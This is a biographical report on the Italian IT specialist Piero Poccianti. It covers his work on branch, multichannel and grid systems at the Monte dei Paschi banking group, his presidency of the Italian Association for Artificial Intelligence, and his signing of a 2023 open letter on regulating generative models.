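# Piero Poccianti: from banking IT to the presidency of the Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence

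## Early computing work and bank systems, 1970 to 2001

Piero Poccianti is an Italian information technology specialist who spent most of his career in the banking group headed by Banca Monte dei Paschi di Siena. He was president of the Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence (AIxIA) from December 2017 to December 2021 and is known mainly for that role. He is also one of the six members of the presidency council that AIxIA (2026) announced in January 2026. His affiliation in the announcement is "ex Monte dei Paschi di Siena", while the other five members all work at universities or at Italy's National Research Council.

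### The association and the bank

Researchers and university professors founded AIxIA in 1988 as a non-profit scientific society. It promotes artificial intelligence research and teaching in Italy, spreads knowledge of the subject, and brings universities and research centres together with companies that build AI products. It holds an annual scientific conference, publishes the journal *Intelligenza Artificiale*, and belongs to the European Association for Artificial Intelligence. Poccianti joined its board in 2000, while working for the bank.

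Monte dei Paschi was founded in Siena in 1472 and is usually described as the oldest bank in the world. By the end of 2000, Poccianti had worked there for about two decades. According to its annual report, *Bilancio consolidato al 31 dicembre 2000* (2001), the MPS Group then had 1,732 branches in Italy and 27,823 employees, about a tenth of them in tax collection.

Poccianti worked for most of that time at Banca Toscana, a regional bank in Florence. The Siena bank had controlled it since 1929, but Banca Toscana kept its own name, board and staff. It also had its own stock exchange listing, recorded in *Banca Toscana SPA Organi Sociali 1998-12-31*, a page from CONSOB, the Italian market regulator. With 4,750 employees at the end of 2000, it was the second-largest bank in the group, after the parent. In November 2008 the parent's board started a merger that ended Banca Toscana's separate existence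 in March 2009. Gruppo MPS's *Il CdA di Banca Monte dei Paschi approva le linee guida* (2008) outlines the merger as part of a plan to rationalise the branch network.

The Consorzio Operativo built and ran information systems for the group's banks. In Italy, a *consorzio* is a body that several firms set up to carry out a shared activity. Poccianti's conference talk *From Web Services to Grid* (2006) quotes the consortium's statutes, which gave it the task of managing information systems and administrative services for the whole group. Its members in 2006 included the parent bank, Banca Toscana, Banca Agricola Mantovana and several of the group's finance companies. Consorzio Operativo Gruppo MPS's *Progetto Disaster Recovery* (2006) reports about 2,300 employees on six sites, with two data centres 90 kilometres apart.

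### Before the bank

Poccianti first worked outside banking, building systems for thematic cartography, process control and industrial automation, according to *Piero Poccianti* (2018), a speaker biography from GARR, Italy's research and education network. No source found for this report gives an employer, client or date for this work.

A thematic map shows one subject across a territory, such as land use or population density. To make one by computer, someone records the boundary of each area as a list of coordinates and assigns the area a figure, such as its inhabitants per square kilometre. The program sorts the figures into classes, gives each class a shade, and sends the result to a plotter or printer. When the figures are updated, the program redraws the map using the same boundaries.

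Process control means keeping a physical quantity near a target. In a heated tank, a sensor repeatedly measures the temperature, and a program opens or closes a fuel valve according to the difference between that reading and the temperature the operator wants. Industrial automation is a broader term that also covers machines that carry out a fixed sequence of steps, such as filling, capping and moving bottles.

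The 1970s were a good time to enter this kind of work. According to *L'Ateneo e il mondo della tecnica*, programmable controllers greatly expanded automatic control and industrial automation in that decade, and the first microprocessors brought computing to new places.

Poccianti's biographies disagree about when he started working in computing. *Piero Poccianti*, the profile on AIxIA's website, and the GARR biography both give 1970. 5G Italy's *Piero Poccianti*, a conference biography from his time as president, and AIxIA's press release of January 2026 give 1974. The earliest of the biographies, in the programme entry for a talk at a computing conference, *Internal Grid experiences in Monte dei Paschi di Siena Group* (Poccianti, 2009), has him working on information technology projects since 1976.

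The biographies amount to three versions with three different dates, because the English text at GARR is nearly identical to the one on AIxIA's website, and the two that give 1974 also share their wording. AIxIA itself has published both 1970 and 1974. The earlier dates may include study or training, with 1976 marking his first professional project. That would fit the 2009 entry, which refers to "projects", but the version with 1974 also uses that word, and no independent document supports any of the three years. The biographies that date his arrival at the bank all give 1980, so his work before banking lasted between four and ten years.

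The 2026 press release calls Poccianti "Dott.", the usual Italian title for a university graduate, but no available biography names a degree, a subject or a university.

### Banca Toscana, 1980 to 1999

Poccianti's 2009 biography is the most detailed account of his years in banking and the only one that divides them into dated stages. It describes him as an IT manager at Banca Toscana from 1980 to 1999. This is consistent with AIxIA and GARR, which place him at the MPS Group from 1980, since Banca Toscana was part of the group. The dated projects begin only in 1990, so it is unclear whether he was a manager in his first years there or started as a programmer and was promoted.

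From 1990 to 1994 Poccianti was in charge of office automation, the computing that office staff use for their own paperwork, such as word processing, spreadsheets, electronic mail and shared files. In a bank this is separate from the systems that hold the accounts. A loan officer might write the letter approving a mortgage on a desktop computer, while the mortgage itself is recorded in a database on the central machine. Office automation usually puts networked computers on many desks, and the bank can later use them for other things.

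From 1995 to 1999, Poccianti worked on what his biography calls the "evolution and renewal" of the branch architecture for Banca Toscana and its parent bank in Siena.

A branch architecture is the arrangement of machines and programs that lets a teller serve a customer. The counter has a workstation and a printer, often connected to a server in the branch, with a line to the central computer that holds the accounts. When a customer withdraws cash, the teller enters the account number and the amount. The workstation checks that the entry makes sense and sends it to the central computer, which checks the balance, updates it and sends back an approval. The branch then prints the receipt. The system has to do this while the customer waits, in hundreds of branches at once. Replacing such a system is difficult because the old one has to keep running. Branches normally change over in batches, so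 for a while the central computer has to work with both old and new equipment.

The MPS Group was integrating the information systems of its two largest banks at the time, which may explain why one project served both. Another employee joined the team monitoring that integration in 1997, according to a CV published by IRPET (2023), Tuscany's regional institute for economic planning. Banks can share central systems much more easily if their counters send and receive messages in the same form. Neither document makes clear how far Poccianti's branch project was part of the integration plan or separate from it.

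### The multichannel architecture, 1999 to 2001

In 1999 Poccianti moved to the Consorzio Operativo, where until 2001 he guided the design and development of a new multichannel architecture for the group's banks. In a multichannel architecture, the different ways customers reach a bank, such as the counter, cash machine, telephone and website, all use the same underlying banking functions.

In an invented example, a customer with 300,000 lire in her account goes to her branch to pay a bill of 200,000. The teller checks her identity card and types in the account, the amount and the payee. The branch program passes these details to a payment function on the central computer. The function reads the balance, finds that it is enough, subtracts 200,000, sends the payment and records the operation. A receipt printed at the counter confirms the payment.

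That afternoon, at home, she tries to pay a second bill of 200,000 lire on the bank's website. A password replaces the identity card and a web page replaces the teller's screen, but the website calls the same payment function as the branch did. The function reads the balance, now 100,000 lire, and refuses the payment.

If the bank had instead built its website as a separate system, with its own payment program and a copy of the previous night's balances, that program would have read 300,000 lire and accepted the second payment, overdrawing the account. The bank could have fixed this fault by refreshing the copy more often, but it would still have had two payment programs and would have had to write and test every new fee or spending limit twice. Each further channel would have added to that work.

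A diagram in Poccianti's 2006 slides shows the MPS Group's channels (branches, cash machines and card terminals, automated branches, a call centre, internet services and mobile phones) connected to a common set of services, with the mainframe behind them. A layer called the broker sits between the programs that request a function and the programs that perform it. Some of the bank's functions ran on the mainframe under CICS, IBM's transaction-processing software, and others ran on Windows or Java servers. Because these systems communicate in different ways, the broker translated each request and routed it to the right system, so that a bank could keep a working mainframe program and still use it from a newer system. The slides list Microsoft and IBM as infrastructure partners. Some of what they show, such as Microsoft's .NET, reached the market only after 2001, so the slides are a better guide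 to the design and its later growth than to what Poccianti's team had finished by 2001.

The same work is also called service-oriented architecture (SOA), meaning software built as separate services that other programs call through a standard interface. *Internal Grid Computing Experiences in Financial Companies* (Poccianti, 2006) says the Consorzio adopted this approach in 1999, but his 2006 slides have the heading "2001 SOA Architecture". Most likely, design began in 1999 and the first services went into use in 2001, which would match the two years his biography gives to the project. The paper also cites the research firm Gartner as saying that the MPS Group was among the first institutions in the world to build such an architecture and offer web services to customers. This claim deserves some caution because Poccianti led the work and does not identify the Gartner report.

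According to Marconi's presentation on the company's management methods, *Un'esperienza di utilizzo della tecnologia per innovare il sistema di management*, the Consorzio dates from 2000 and later grew by absorbing other units. Poccianti, however, places himself there in 1999. The work may have begun in an earlier structure that the new company took over, or one of the dates may be imprecise. The Consorzio was certainly operating in 2000, because one of the group's small private banks, Banca Steinhauslin, moved its computing there that year. Gruppo MPS lists the one-off costs of the move among the reasons why the bank's general expenses rose by 22%.

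The change of company may not have changed much for Poccianti. His 2006 paper lists a Consorzio address in Florence, Banca Toscana's home city, and an email address that was still at Banca Toscana.

The new architecture arrived just as customers were taking up remote banking in large numbers. The group's contracts for banking by internet, telephone and other remote channels rose from 66,903 at the end of 1999 to 455,532 a year later. Internet and mobile banking contracts alone rose from 30,713 to 231,784. Part of the increase came from Banca 121, a bank specialising in new ways of selling financial products, which the group bought in January 2000. Banca 121 had over 145,000 of the contracts, but the remaining 310,000 or so were still more than four times the 1999 total. The annual report counts contracts signed and does not show how many of these customers used the services.

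The figures don't show how much of this growth depended on Poccianti's project. AIxIA credits him with work on internet banking as well as branch systems, and Banca Toscana had opened a "virtual branch", BTWEB, by the end of 2000, but no document links him to that service by name. In March 2001 the group planned to use a multichannel system to offer basic services through every channel, which would lower the cost of distribution, and to keep the more valuable business in the branches. By the end of that year Poccianti's part in designing the system was over, and his later work at the Consorzio was in technology research.

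## Technology research at Monte dei Paschi from 2001

By March 2009 Poccianti was a director at the Consorzio Operativo and head of its Osservatorio Tecnologico ("technology observatory"), a research unit also called the Competence Center. Its task was to find new technologies that the group could use in its information systems. In his biography for a conference talk that month, Poccianti places the unit on the staff of the Consorzio's general manager, which suggests that it reported to top management rather than to a department that built or ran systems. He also describes himself as responsible for all research in the MPS Group, not only the Consorzio's.

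The biography does not give the date of his appointment. His slides from September 2006 list him in a staff unit for planning and strategic development, and a press release about a payments system (Microsoft, 2007) calls him head of the "Technology Lab". These may be earlier names for the Osservatorio, or he may have changed posts.

The group had grown a little since 2000. Poccianti's slides list 1,886 branches in Italy, 33 branches and offices abroad, 2,180 cash machines, 66,930 card terminals and about 27,000 employees.

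### Web services

Poccianti showed these slides in Geneva at a conference of EGEE, a European project that built a shared computing network for scientists. He presented the bank's work as a progression from the service-oriented architecture of 2001 to web services in 2003 and then an internal computing grid in 2005.

Web services let programs call each other through standard internet messages. Two systems inside one bank can exchange data in a private format that their programmers have agreed on, but an outside company would have to learn that format first. Web services remove much of this work because both sides already use the same message standards. For a consumer loan, a bank's program could send the customer's details and the loan amount to the lender's program and receive a decision in the same form.

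Poccianti's examples include loan exchanges between the banks and Consum.it, insurance simulations for MPS Vita, card payments through a "virtual" terminal, and digitally signed payment and collection orders. He dates them to 2003 in the talk's outline but heads the list "Web Services since 2001", so the first of them probably came into use with the new architecture.

### The problem of idle computers

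These services connected the group's computers but did not use more of their capacity. In his paper on the grid, Poccianti starts from a Gartner study that found organisations typically used only 15 to 30 percent of their Intel machines' capacity. He presented the paper at a workshop on grid technology for finance in Palermo in February 2006, and *Proceedings of Science* published it in May 2007.

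At that rate, 1,000 machines have idle capacity equal to 700 to 850 machines. Poccianti expected the MPS Group to have 1,000 central Windows servers. His slides give a lower Gartner figure for Intel servers, 10 to 15 percent, and put desktop computers below 10 percent. Mainframes ran at about 80 percent. The bank therefore had a nearly full mainframe and many cheaper computers that were mostly idle, while new accounting and banking rules were adding heavy calculations.

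A company can recover only part of the idle capacity, partly because machines are busier at some hours than the average suggests. If the 1,000 machines run at 50 percent for eight hours of the day and at 5 percent for the other sixteen, their average is 20 percent, but the spare capacity equals 950 machines at night and only 500 during the day. If the bank also keeps every machine below 70 percent, so that a sudden rush of customers does not slow the service, the usable capacity in working hours falls to the equivalent of 200 machines.

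Some tasks are also hard to divide. A calculation might need ten hours on one computer, including one hour of steps that must be done in order. Fifty computers can share the other nine hours of work and finish it in about 11 minutes, but the whole job still takes an hour and 11 minutes. That is about 8.5 times faster than one computer, and adding more machines cannot bring the total below an hour.

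Moving data also takes time. Sending 10 gigabytes over a 100-megabit-per-second line takes over 13 minutes, which is wasted if the calculation needs only two. Poccianti therefore limited the grid to tasks that needed much processing but relatively little data, and whose parts were largely independent. Security narrows the choice further, because a bank cannot send customers' records to just any idle computer.

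Other obstacles are cost and office politics. HPCwire's *Making the Case for Enterprise Grids* (2007) describes software licences charged per machine, which could cancel the saving on a grid of 100 computers. It also reports that IT departments used to running their own equipment could resist sharing it. The Consorzio may have met less resistance, since it already managed information systems for the whole group.

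### How the grid worked

The Consorzio began studying grid computing in 2004 with Condor, software from the University of Wisconsin that sends jobs to idle computers. Late that year it decided to build its own system with Avanade, a joint venture between Accenture and Microsoft. The system, called AGA (Avanade Grid Based Architecture), went into production in January 2005.

A user submitted a job to AGA, which placed it in a queue. The system then scheduled the parts of the job across the machines according to priority and availability, monitored their progress and notified the user when the job was finished. The machines communicated through web services, so the grid reused the methods of the earlier projects. Avanade and the Consorzio wrote AGA for Microsoft's .NET, but it could also send work to Linux computers through programs written in Java.

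In his paper, Poccianti describes a grid of about 50 servers and desktop computers, only a few of them dedicated to it. In the Geneva talk, seven months after the Palermo workshop, the figure was about 200 servers, none of them dedicated. The grid may have quadrupled in that time, or he may have counted machines that were available but not yet in regular use.

Avanade later offered the platform to others. *Avanade Grid achievements and EGEE collaboration benefits* (Sgherri, 2007) dates the project's start to three years earlier, which matches Poccianti's account. It mentions heavy financial calculations but doesn't name a client.

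### What the bank ran on it

The first application analysed visits to the group's websites. The Consorzio managed about 50 sites on 476 copies of web server software, each of which logged the pages visitors requested. The task suits a grid well because computers can count the visits in separate logs at the same time, and a final step adds up the results.

The accounting application followed in the summer of 2005. It produced reports under IAS 32 and 39, international standards on how companies present and value financial instruments such as loans, bonds and derivatives. The supplier sold a mainframe version for large banks and a smaller version for small ones. Poccianti's team ran the smaller version on the grid and found that it could handle a large bank. But Windows lacked the mainframe's tools for managing long series of jobs, so the team had to write its own. Poccianti reports "a lot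 of problems" before the system worked well.

The group chose Algorithmics software for market risk (the possible loss from changes in prices and interest rates) to meet the Basel II rules on bank capital. Such calculations often value the same investments many times under different assumptions, so the work can be split among several computers. The Consorzio considered a Sun computer and a rival grid product, DataSynapse, before choosing AGA with Linux machines.

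The grid also loaded data for a system that monitored compliance for senior managers, and it produced account statements and other customer documents. The case for leaving the mainframe was clearest for these documents, because some batches took more than four days there.

| Calculation | In production | Time without the grid | Time on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website visits | January 2005 | About 8 hours on two four-processor servers (estimate) | 3 hours (paper) or 2 hours (slides) |
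| IAS 32 and 39 | July or August 2005 | Not given | About 8 hours (paper) or under 1 hour (slides) |
| Basel II market risk | Late 2005 | Not given | Not given |
| Management monitoring | January 2006 | Not given | Not given |
| Customer documents, first bank | 2006 or slightly earlier | 6 hours on the mainframe | 2 hours |

The best comparison is for customer documents. The grid did the first bank's work in a third of the time the mainframe had needed, using only a "few machines", according to Poccianti. It is unclear when the application started running. In the paper, he describes it as already working, but a list in the September slides dates it to December 2006, which was then still in the future. That may have been the target for extending it to the other banks, or a mistake for December 2005.

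The result for website visits is weaker evidence because the team only expected conventional servers to take eight hours and did not measure it. The grid also mainly reduced waiting time. Two servers with four processors each use up to 64 processor-hours in eight hours. A grid needs about 21 processors of equal speed to do the same work in three hours. It finishes sooner because more machines share the job, so the bank saves money only if those machines would otherwise have been idle.

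No speed-up can be calculated for the accounting reports because the group chose the grid from the start and never ran the mainframe version. The paper gives a time of eight hours, while the slides give less than one. The difference could reflect a real improvement, or the slides could refer to a single job and the paper to the full set.

The grid clearly worked as a production system for several demanding tasks, but how much money it saved the bank is unknown. Poccianti gives no figure. He writes of "cost cutting" in the paper, but in the slides he lists the cost advantage as "perceived". A full account would have to weigh the mainframe time saved against Avanade's fees, software licences and the tools his team had to write.

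### Plans and other projects

In 2006 the Consorzio was testing whether it could move more overnight and batch work from the mainframe to the grid, including programs in the older languages Cobol and PL/1. Poccianti also wanted to open the grid to customers. In the abstract of his Geneva talk, he forecasts external services and a new way of sourcing computing.

Poccianti had in mind companies and public bodies that send a bank large files of payments, such as a month's salaries. An ordinary web service answers a short request and keeps no record of it for the next one. But a customer submitting 20,000 salaries needs to send the file, start the processing, disconnect, and later find out which payments failed and when the job ended, so the service must keep a record of the job between messages. Poccianti proposed using WSRF, a standard for web services that keep such records, which would also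 let the bank's grid work with grids elsewhere.

A new system for corporate payments followed in 2007, although Microsoft's announcement does not mention the grid. The MPS Group developed it with Microsoft, Avanade and the IT company Getronics. Previously, the mainframe had processed payment orders in daily batches. The new system could pass orders directly to the other bank in a standard format, and customers could follow their transactions and balances online. Poccianti said that companies in Italy already made about 95 percent of their credit transfer and collection requests electronically, so the system had to handle the existing standard messages without disrupting customers.

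Microsoft says the system cut payment times from a few days to almost real time and operating costs by more than half. The trade publication Finextra reported that the bank hoped for faster payments and a saving of up to 50 percent. Finextra's version is safer because Microsoft was selling the software and gives no figures for costs before and after.

The Competence Center also worked on banking by television. Its slides, *Le attività del Gruppo MPS per la TV digitale*, describe a joint laboratory with a university, which built prototypes for banking and shopping on digital television, but do not name Poccianti. The university knew the technology and the needs of public administration, while the Consorzio contributed its security experience and existing banking services. The team considered adding a shared login and access to public services, but ended the presentation by asking whether viewers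 always need interactivity. There is no sign that the prototypes became a service for customers.

Poccianti spoke about grid computing again on 3 March 2009, in a 20-minute talk in Catania at a joint meeting of EGEE's users and the Open Grid Forum, which develops grid standards. The talk was part of a session on experiences with grid applications. The programme has his biography instead of a summary of the talk, so it gives no new timings and no indication of whether the 2006 plans had succeeded.

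Poccianti's responsibilities may have changed soon afterwards. According to IRPET's *Marco Raggiaschi* (2023), the CV of another Consorzio manager, Raggiaschi led an innovation staff responsible for research and development from 2009 to 2011. He also ran a computer science laboratory with the University of Siena. The Osservatorio may have become part of this staff or continued alongside it, and Poccianti's projects at the bank after the Catania talk are undocumented.

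### Artificial intelligence applications

According to several biographies, Poccianti worked on artificial intelligence at the bank, but none specifies a system, a task or a date. Their wording also varies. In the Italian text that GARR published in October 2018, AIxIA writes that he worked on innovation projects, "also" building AI applications. The English version beside it says he worked on innovation projects, "in particular" using AI systems, which makes AI sound like the main part of the work. The biography for 5G Italy, also from AIxIA, lists AI applications last, after items that include bank counters and office automation.

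Poccianti describes no AI application in the 2006 paper or slides, and in the 2009 biography he mentions AI only in connection with his membership of AIxIA's council. The grid distributed work according to set policies and is not an example of AI. He may well have built AI systems for the bank, perhaps before the grid or after 2009, but the only evidence is short biographies that he or the association probably supplied.

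### Leaving the bank

According to the Italian biography of October 2018, Poccianti was then working ("lavora") at the MPS Group, where he had started in 1980. AIxIA's press release of January 2026, which the National Research Council (CNR) also published, lists him as formerly of the bank. If both descriptions are accurate, he left between those dates.

The biographies from the years between do little to narrow down when Poccianti left the group. A 2019 AIxIA text repeats that he "has worked" there since 1980, and the 2021 5G Italy biography doesn't mention the bank. AIxIA's website kept the 1980 sentence even after adding that his presidency ended in December 2021. The association evidently reused old text, so even the October 2018 statement may have been out of date when GARR published it. Poccianti had certainly left by January 2026, but the year and the reason are not on record.

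## AIxIA board member and president, 2000 to 2021

Poccianti began his work for AIxIA while he was at the bank. He joined the board in 2000, was vice-president by May 2016, and was president from December 2017 to December 2021. All three posts were unsalaried.

### How AIxIA chooses its president

Under AIxIA's *Statuto* (2018), the general assembly of members elects a board of eight to sixteen people by secret ballot, for two years. Each member who has paid the annual fee has one vote and can also cast votes for up to three absent members. The board then chooses a president from among its members, along with one or two vice-presidents, a secretary general and a treasurer. The candidate with the most votes wins, even without a majority, and the board can also choose by acclamation.

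Poccianti's four years as president therefore spanned two boards. The members must have elected the second around the end of 2019, and that board must have kept him as president. The statute sets no limit on the number of terms.

The president calls and chairs board and assembly meetings and is the association's legal representative. But the board has the power to manage the association and decides by a simple majority of those present, so a president cannot set policy alone.

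Companies can also join AIxIA, and the members can elect a company's delegate to the board. The company cannot then replace that delegate. A delegate who leaves the company can keep the seat by joining as an individual and paying the fee. It is not known whether Poccianti first joined as Monte dei Paschi's delegate or in his own name, but in either case he could stay on the board after leaving the bank.

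### From vice-president to president

The earliest evidence of Poccianti as an officer of the association is a news item from the Italian agency AGI (2016) about a seminar in Florence on 13 May 2016. AIxIA organised the seminar, "Robot, Amico o Nemico" ("Robot, Friend or Foe"), with the support of Monte dei Paschi, in the bank's auditorium. Poccianti, as vice-president, was to give the introduction. Amedeo Cesta, the president, was then to speak on AI and social change, and Nicola Costantino, who ran the Puglia water company, on whether the machine-breaker Ned Ludd had been right. AGI also cites forecasts of job losses, including the possibility that robots would replace 40 percent of American workers by 2021, but these are not evidence of Poccianti's own views.

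Cesta preceded Poccianti as president. He is a research director at the National Research Council who works on automated planning and scheduling, and he led AIxIA from December 2013 to December 2017, according to *Amedeo Cesta*, a profile from his institute, ISTC-CNR. He later became vice-president, probably under Poccianti, because two other people held the vice-presidencies by January 2022.

Poccianti was an unusual choice because he came from a company. AIxIA's *About us* page from his time in office lists eight earlier presidents and places six of them at universities or research institutes: Cesta, Paola Mello, Marco Gori, Piero Torasso, Oliviero Stock and Luigia Carlucci Aiello. It gives no affiliation for the other two, Roberto Serra and Marco Schaerf, so Poccianti may not have been the first president from industry.

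AIxIA's members elected a new board on 15 December 2021, and Gianluigi Greco of the University of Calabria became president. In *BOARD ELECTIONS AND NEW APPOINTMENTS* (2022), the association thanked Poccianti and the outgoing board for their work from 2018 to 2021.

### What AIxIA did under his presidency

AIxIA turned 30 in 2018. That year it held its annual scientific conference in Trento from 20 to 23 November, and a public event in the city the same week called "Angeli e demoni dell'intelligenza artificiale" ("Angels and Demons of Artificial Intelligence"). Greco's university hosted the 2019 conference in Rende from 19 to 22 November.

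In November 2018 AIxIA also announced that it had reached 1,000 members, up from 281 in 2014 and 191 in 2015, according to Cesta's report to the members (*Assemblea dell'Associazione*, 2016). The conference accounts for part of any year's total because only members could attend and newcomers had to join first (AIxIA, *Registration procedure*, 2019). In 2016 the association had just 61 members by 12 May, months before that year's conference. But there was a conference in 2015 as well, so this rule can't explain a fivefold increase by itself. Interest in AI was growing quickly in those years, and AIxIA may have changed how it counted members. It is hard to credit the growth to Poccianti, who had been president for less than a year.

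The association's most lasting new activity was the AI Forum, a one-day event for companies. AIxIA announced it during the anniversary celebrations and held it on 12 April 2019 at Palazzo Mezzanotte, the seat of the Milan stock exchange. According to Mediakey's *AI Forum*, it was meant to show businesses practical uses of AI and bring them together with researchers. The forum continued after his presidency. AIxIA's *AI Forum 2026* (2026) announces the eighth edition, which fits one forum a year since 2019.

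For the wider public, AIxIA listed an event for students on 28 March 2019 and one in May on whether future factories would still have people in them. A meeting on a "new renaissance" for people and the planet followed in Florence in October. The association also gave travel grants and a prize, named after former president Torasso, for students and young researchers who explained AI to the public.

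Working groups did much of AIxIA's specialist work. Eight were active early in Poccianti's presidency, on subjects including robotics, machine learning, language processing, cultural heritage and AI for older people. AIxIA's website later listed twelve, with new groups on cybersecurity, healthcare, economics and strategic reasoning, and business processes. Some of these may have formed after 2021.

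AIxIA reported in January 2019 that it had contributed to the European guidelines on AI. These were probably the ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, since an expert group set up by the European Commission had published a draft for comment the month before. It is unclear whether the association also helped with Italy's national AI strategy or spoke at parliamentary hearings.

AIxIA's notices present all this as the association's work. As president, Poccianti chaired the board responsible for it, but the notices don't show which projects he proposed or ran himself.

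### Interviews and conference appearances

Before he became president, Poccianti gave a joint interview to *Forbes Italia* with Cesta, who was then in office, according to ISTC-CNR's *artificial Intelligence*. AIxIA listed appearances by him on the website Orizzontenergia in September 2017 and on TADÀ in January 2018. In March 2019 he appeared on *Italia 4.0*, a programme on the business channel Class CNBC.

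The notices of these interviews don't describe his arguments, and no published reply to any of them has been found. In early 2018 AIxIA's website carried articles on work and AI and on the "rebirth of a nation", but its news list names no author for them, so they can't be treated as evidence of Poccianti's views.

His conference appearances are only slightly better documented. On 3 October 2018 he joined a panel in the session "The AI (R)evolution" at the GARR conference. A 2019 speaker profile held by the organisation Assaif and a 2021 profile for 5G Italy both describe him as president of AIxIA, but neither gives the subject of a talk. Both the title and the purpose are recorded for only one talk, which he gave in Milan in the summer of 2019.

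### The Campus Party talk on cloud, fog and edge

Poccianti spoke at the 2019 Campus Party, a gathering for people interested in technology, held in Milan from 24 to 27 July. His talk was called "Stato dell'arte e prospettive dell'Intelligenza Artificiale: architetture Cloud, Fog e Edge" ("State of the art and prospects of artificial intelligence: cloud, fog and edge architectures"). The journalist Alberto Laratro interviewed him about it for *Impactscool Magazine*. The introduction to the interview also appeared in *Lo sviluppo dell'IA fra sostenibilità ambientale e impatto dei Makers* (Laratro, 2019), in the magazine of the Fondazione Bruno Kessler, a research institute in Trento. According to the introduction, the talk was meant to explain which AI architectures were available to makers, people who build their own digital devices, and to show that environmentally friendly AI was possible.

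In the introduction, which contains none of Poccianti's answers, Laratro also writes that more complex algorithms need much more electricity and that this inevitably increases carbon dioxide emissions. "Inevitably" is too strong, because emissions depend on how the electricity is generated.

The three terms in the title refer to where a computation runs. Cloud computing uses a remote data centre, edge computing uses the device that collects the data, and fog computing uses a machine between the two.

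Suppose a museum has 20 cameras that count visitors day and night. Each camera produces 4 megabits of compressed video per second, or about 43 gigabytes a day. A program has to find the people in each picture and follow them from one picture to the next, so it doesn't count anyone twice.

If the museum uses the cloud, the cameras send all their video to a data centre, using a total of 80 megabits per second of the museum's internet connection all day. With fog computing, the video travels only as far as a server in the basement, which sends out a 100-byte message with the total every minute. This server receives the video from every room, so it can also correct the count when two cameras film the same visitor. With edge computing, a chip inside each camera does the counting, so the video never leaves the camera. Each camera sends its own 100-byte message every minute.

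The electricity needed depends on the equipment. In this example, a 300-watt server in the data centre handles 100 cameras, and cooling adds a fifth to its consumption. The basement server draws 200 watts, and each camera chip draws 5 watts. These are round figures chosen for illustration.

| Where the counting happens | Data leaving the museum per day | Electricity for counting per day |
|---|---|---|
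| Cloud | 864 gigabytes | 1.7 kWh |
| Fog | 0.14 megabytes | 4.8 kWh |
| Edge | 2.9 megabytes | 2.4 kWh |

Edge computing cuts the traffic by a factor of 300,000, but the counting takes more electricity than in the cloud. Whether it saves energy overall depends on how much energy the network uses to move the video. At 10 watt-hours per gigabyte, sending 864 gigabytes takes 8.6 kWh. The cloud version then needs more than 10 kWh a day, over four times as much as the edge version. The two use the same amount of energy at about 0.8 watt-hours per gigabyte.

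The energy used for transmission is hard to estimate because routers and cables use much of their power whether or not they are busy. If the museum's connection is already running and has spare capacity, the extra video may add very little, and the cloud could be the most economical choice. Edge computing also saves little on transmission if the museum already sends its video to an outside security company.

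Fog computing does worst in this example because its server handles only 20 cameras, while each server in the data centre handles 100. If the basement server could handle 60 cameras on the same power, and the museum had that many, the server's consumption per camera would fall by two-thirds. Poccianti had dealt with the same waste at the bank, where the grid put idle computers to use. But he had reserved the grid for jobs that needed a lot of calculation but little data. Counting people in video takes a lot of data and produces a small result, which is a good reason to do the work close to the camera.

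A full comparison would also include the energy used to make 20 extra chips and to train the counting program, which usually happens on large computers regardless of where the program later runs. Emissions also depend on the source of the electricity. A data centre that runs on hydropower could use more energy than a camera chip on a coal-heavy grid and still cause lower carbon dioxide emissions.

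Energy was only one reason for moving work out of the cloud at the time. Cardellini's 2018/19 university lecture *Fog Computing* lists performance, security, bandwidth and reliability among the problems that made a cloud-only design impractical for many uses. The museum's edge cameras, for instance, would keep counting if the internet connection failed, and no pictures of visitors would leave the building.

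AIxIA's researchers were working on related questions. Its conference in Rende that November included a workshop on AI in connected devices. APICe's *1st Workshop "AI & IoT"* (2019) describes these devices as computing while they interact with each other, with people and with their surroundings.

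## Public roles after the presidency, 2022 to 2026

Poccianti stayed on AIxIA's board after Greco succeeded him as president. Most of what is known about his public activity since then comes from an open letter of November 2023 and AIxIA's January 2026 announcement of its new officers.

### The open letter on generative models

On 26 November 2023 a group of AI researchers, most of them Italian, issued the *Lettera aperta della comunità scientifica per la regolamentazione dei modelli generativi* ("Open letter from the scientific community for the regulation of generative models"). They asked the Italian government to support clear rules for the makers of large generative models in the European Union's AI Act, then in its final negotiations. Poccianti signed as "Past President AIxIA" and listed no employer.

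AIxIA also signed, along with eight other associations and institutions, including the Italian societies for computer vision and computational linguistics. The individual signatories included two of the world's best-known AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and AIxIA's two vice-presidents at the time, Davide Bacciu and Chiara Ghidini.

The letter does not name its drafters, so Poccianti's signature shows that he agreed with the text but not that he wrote any of it. He is ninth in a list of individuals that is not alphabetical, so he may have signed early. He also sat on the association's board and may have had a say in its decision to sign. Under its statute, AIxIA can pursue its aims through research, training, public events and support for policymaking.

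### What the signatories argued

The letter concerns foundation models, large models that one company trains on huge amounts of data and others adapt for their own products. GPT-4 is one of its examples. A single model can end up in products for schools, hospitals, factories and public offices.

The signatories began with the faults of these models. Makers did not disclose enough about the training data or its origin. The models showed bias and made unpredictable errors, and people could easily use them to produce disinformation. It was hard to explain why a model had given a particular answer or made a mistake. The signatories added that nobody could yet judge the longer-term effects on society and the economy, including "existential risks" to democracy, science and work.

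Their main argument, however, was economic. Large companies outside Europe made most of the models, while many European and Italian companies built products on top of them. If the AI Act placed no duties on the makers, these smaller companies would bear full responsibility for complying, even though they had no control over the models inside their products. Rules for the makers would protect European industry rather than hold it back.

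The signatories also rejected model cards (documents in which a maker describes what its model can do and where it fails) and voluntary codes of conduct as substitutes for law, because nobody could penalise a company for ignoring them. They wrote that experience had amply shown such measures to be insufficient, but gave no examples. They wanted light but certain regulation, and did not propose specific duties or say how large a model had to be for the rules to apply.

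### The position of Italy, France and Germany

The Italian government had just taken the opposite side. About a week before the letter, Reuters reported on a joint paper in which Italy, France and Germany called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models. The three governments argued that the risks lay in how people applied AI rather than in the technology itself, and opposed what they called untested norms. Under their plan, makers would have to publish model cards. There would be no penalties at first, but the EU could introduce them later if companies broke the codes.

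The governments also had an industrial interest, because strict duties on makers of large models would apply to two young European companies, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, as well as to their American competitors. The open letter treats European companies almost entirely as users of other people's models, so it does not address the burden on European makers.

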